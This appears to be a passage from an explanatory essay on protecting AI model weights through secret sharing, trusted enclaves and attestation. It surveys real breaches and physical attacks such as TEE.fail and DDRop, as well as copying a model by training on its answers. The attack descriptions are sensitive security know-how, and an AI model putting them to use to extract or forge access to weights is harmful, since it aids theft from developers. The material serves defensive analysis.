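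The product 4 × 9 stands for a large computation. *W*_M has as many entries as the model has weights, and the developer has to multiply its part of the activations by all of them, which takes as many multiplications as running those layers normally. A developer with enough hardware to do that could run the model itself and would not need to give the servers anything.

Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data, could in principle move this work to the servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) calls its computational overhead prohibitive for large cloud models.

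Huang and colleagues' system, Talaria, instead leaves the multiplications by weights to ordinary graphics processors and does everything else on a protected machine. To hide an activation of 5, the protected machine adds a random mask, say 30, and sends 35 to the graphics processor. If the weight is 6, the graphics processor returns 35 × 6 = 210. The protected machine subtracts 30 × 6 = 180 and gets 30, which is 5 × 6. It works out the 180 from products that the graphics processor supplied in advance, so it does not need the weight itself.

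Talaria hides the client's prompt from the cloud provider, whose graphics processors hold the weights in the clear. To hide the weights as well, a developer would have to give those processors only *W*_S, and someone would still have to multiply by *W*_M.

The developer also cannot save effort by letting the servers see the activations, because the servers could then calculate the weights. If an input of 5 produced an output of 30, for example, they could divide to get the weight, 6. In a layer that is 25,600 activations wide, 25,600 independent inputs and their outputs are enough to solve for every weight, and a prompt of about 19,000 words could provide them. In Talaria, the protected machine sees both the inputs and the outputs, so Huang and colleagues restrict it to approved software without general tools for solving such equations.

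Communication delays could be as serious a problem as the computation. Suppose a model has 128 layers, each layer needs ten exchanges with the developer, and each exchange takes 10 milliseconds. The exchanges alone then take 12.8 seconds per token. If the servers also send the developer 2.2 gigabytes per token, as estimated earlier for a trillion-parameter model, the transfer adds about 18 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second line.

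The design breaks if anyone obtains *W*_M, even years later, because the servers may have kept *W*_S. Generating *W*_M from a short seed would save storage but make this theft much easier. The developer may also still have complete copies of the weights from training, which would be easier to use than *W*_M. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying unencrypted copies once the protected version is ready.

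A mandatory share makes more sense when two organisations have to approve every use of a model. An outside custodian could hold *W*_M, for example, while the developer ran the servers with *W*_S. Neither could use the model alone, but the custodian would need enough hardware to do half the computation.

This design has two of the three properties. It has independent randomness if the mediator draws *W*_M and its later masks honestly, and it has programmability because the mediator can run any model. It does not isolate the servers from one another. The necessity theorem of Alwen and colleagues applies to protocols that must preserve collusion limits for every task, which is more than this design tries to do.

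### Sealing the weights in an enclave

*W*_S is an encrypted copy of the weights, and *W*_M is the key. In the mandatory-share design, the key never leaves the mediator, so the mediator has to work on every layer. An enclave avoids this work by keeping the key in a protected part of the server's own machine that the operator is not supposed to be able to reach.

Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describe how this works for a whole model:

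1. The developer encrypts the weights, puts the encrypted copy in ordinary cloud storage and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. The operator's machine starts the enclave program, which creates a temporary pair of keys.
3. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the program and contains the temporary public key. This step is called attestation.
4. The key service checks the statement. If it accepts the program, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave.
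5. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them over an encrypted connection to a graphics processor with similar protections.

A client can then encrypt a prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave runs the model on decrypted weights and returns an encrypted answer. The developer takes part when the machine starts, but not in each multiplication.

The developer has to trust the processor makers, the enclave program, and everyone who can change the key service's rules. If the key service runs in the operator's cloud, the operator may be able to get around those rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service and makes a simple edit to the access policy that lets him decrypt the weights. The developer can run the key service on its own machine, but then has to secure that machine and check the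 attestations correctly. The service can also run inside the enclave, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a recommendation of this kind from the research organisation RAND for models that state-backed thieves might target.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that the program is safe. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique points out that approving a program does not remove any function it has for exporting the weights. The developer and the operator therefore both need to inspect the source code and check that the finished program matches it, for example by each building the program separately and comparing the results.

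### Enclaves in use

Companies already sell access to models in enclaves, an approach the industry calls confidential computing. According to Google Cloud, Google offers Gemini models in customers' own data centres on Nvidia hardware with confidential computing. Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Bring Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises* reports that the set-up keeps customers' prompts private and lets the model's owner guard against unauthorised access. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that runs models on Intel or AMD processors whose memory the cloud operator should not be able to read.

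The confidential-computing company OPAQUE has published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing keys to such machines. It resembles a mandatory share in that a custodian holds the key and can refuse to renew a machine's permission, after which the machine has to stop and erase the key. But a machine that has extracted the weights no longer needs permission. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE tested the exchange on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but that the standard is still a developer preview and its public demonstration uses made-up attestations.

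Smaller providers have used enclaves to protect prompts, with mixed results. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches that became public in November 2026, the same month OpenAI said it was testing private inference. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave. At NEAR AI, attackers ran their own code by exploiting software inside the enclave. An administrative function had no password, and a second bug let outside requests reach it. Volunteer auditors had noticed the missing password in August.

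Neither breach required an attack on the processor. If an enclave like NEAR AI's contained secret weights, code running inside it could read them.

### When the operator owns the machine

An operator that wants to pool shares can also attack its own hardware. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on enclaves published in 2025, all use a device that sits between the processor and its memory.

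*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack device built for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. The device was used to extract secret attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. AMD's processors were also vulnerable, and so were Nvidia's protections, because those protections depend on the Intel or AMD machine that contains the graphics processor.

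DDRop, an attack that De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, makes a processor accept old data from memory as current. The device it uses costs $159 in parts, and an attacker needs only one brief visit to install it. On Intel machines, the team could read a protected program's memory and forge attestations.

A forged attestation can be as damaging to a developer as a direct theft, because the key service would send the key to a machine with no protection. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the hardware made it or an attacker made it with a stolen signing key.

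Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks, SecurityWeek reported. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with distrust of the operator, because the same cloud company usually owns the hardware and runs the software that manages it, as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains. Under the security model, the company is untrusted when it runs that software but trusted not to physically attack its own machines.

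Server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, and both Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit this weakness. A fix is unlikely soon because it would require new hardware, as Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*.

Sakurai proposes that organisations certify which machines they manage, so that a client can reject a machine in an attacker's garage. The check adds about five milliseconds. It would also help against a separate attack, described in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), that diverts a client's connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. But Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the certified machines. If the organisation that manages a machine itself wants the weights, its certificate offers no protection.

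### What secret sharing adds to enclaves

An operator that breaks into an enclave holding a whole model gets all of its weights. If the developer splits the weights between enclaves at different companies, each company has to break into its own enclave, and then they have to pool their shares. This is harder than pooling shares from unprotected disks, but needing a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment may not deter two companies that are willing to steal a valuable model.

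Using processors from different manufacturers helps if a flaw affects only one of them. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes such a flaw in AMD's design, which an operator can exploit with software alone to read protected memory or forge attestations. If reconstructing the weights required one share from an AMD enclave and another from an Intel enclave, this attack would expose only the AMD share.

Suppose each manufacturer's enclaves have a 1% chance per year of a flaw that exposes their contents. A model stored whole in one enclave then has a 1% chance of exposure each year. If one share is on Intel hardware, the other is on AMD hardware, and both are needed to recover the model, the chance falls to one in 10,000, provided the flaws are independent. A flaw that affects both manufacturers removes this advantage, and the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 affected both.

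The threshold has to match the number of manufacturers. If the developer has only Intel and AMD processors for Dong and colleagues' three servers, two of the servers must use the same make. A flaw in that make then exposes a qualified set, and the chance of exposure returns to 1%. Arm has designed a third kind of enclave, but Sakurai tested it on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

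Secret sharing also brings back the overhead of computing on shares, which enclaves otherwise avoid. A developer could get some of the benefit with less overhead by putting half of the model's layers in an Intel enclave and half in an AMD enclave. Each would run its own layers at normal speed and pass encrypted activations to the other. But a thief who broke into one enclave would get half of the real weights, whereas a single share reveals nothing.

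Another low-overhead option is to split the decryption key so that two custodians must approve its release. This protects the stored weights against either custodian acting alone, but an enclave that receives both parts of the key can decrypt the model by itself.

The three designs compare as follows:

| | Isolated sites | Mandatory share | Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Walls, guards and one filtered cable per site | None between servers; the mediator keeps its share apart | Hardware hides the weights or shares from operators |
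| Independent randomness | From the mediator | From the mediator | From the enclave |
| Programmability | Yes | Yes | Yes, and attestation identifies the program |
| Main cost | Computing on shares, and guarding every site for years | Computing on shares, with the mediator working on every layer | Securing the software and key service; also computing on shares if the developer splits the weights |
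| How it fails | Someone carries shares out, or the mediator passes them on | The mediator's share reaches the servers | Operators attack their own hardware, or the software has a flaw |

Whether enclaves provide isolation depends on what the developer wants to prevent. The hardware may keep operators from reading the shares, but it does not stop them from talking to each other. If the enclaves leak the shares, nothing in the design stops the operators from pooling them.

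### Copying a model through its answers

None of the three designs stops clients from training another model to imitate the answers they receive. If the original model is simple enough, clients could even work out its weights. For example, if a model multiplies two inputs by two secret weights and adds the results, a client who sends the inputs 1 and 0 gets the first weight back, and sending 0 and 1 gives the second. A language model is far too complicated for this to work, but an imitation with different weights may still do many of the same tasks well enough to be worth having.

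No choice of sharing scheme or mediator can stop clients from using the model's answers to train a copy, because the ideal functionality gives them the same answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore include defences against extraction from the deployed model among the requirements for keeping weights confidential. The developer might limit the number of queries, return only text instead of detailed scores, or look for clients whose questions seem designed to collect training data.

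Private prompts make that last defence harder. A developer that can read queries can compare them across many accounts. If an enclave hides prompts from the developer, that comparison has to run inside the enclave. This adds code to the program that holds the decrypted weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping that program as small as possible.
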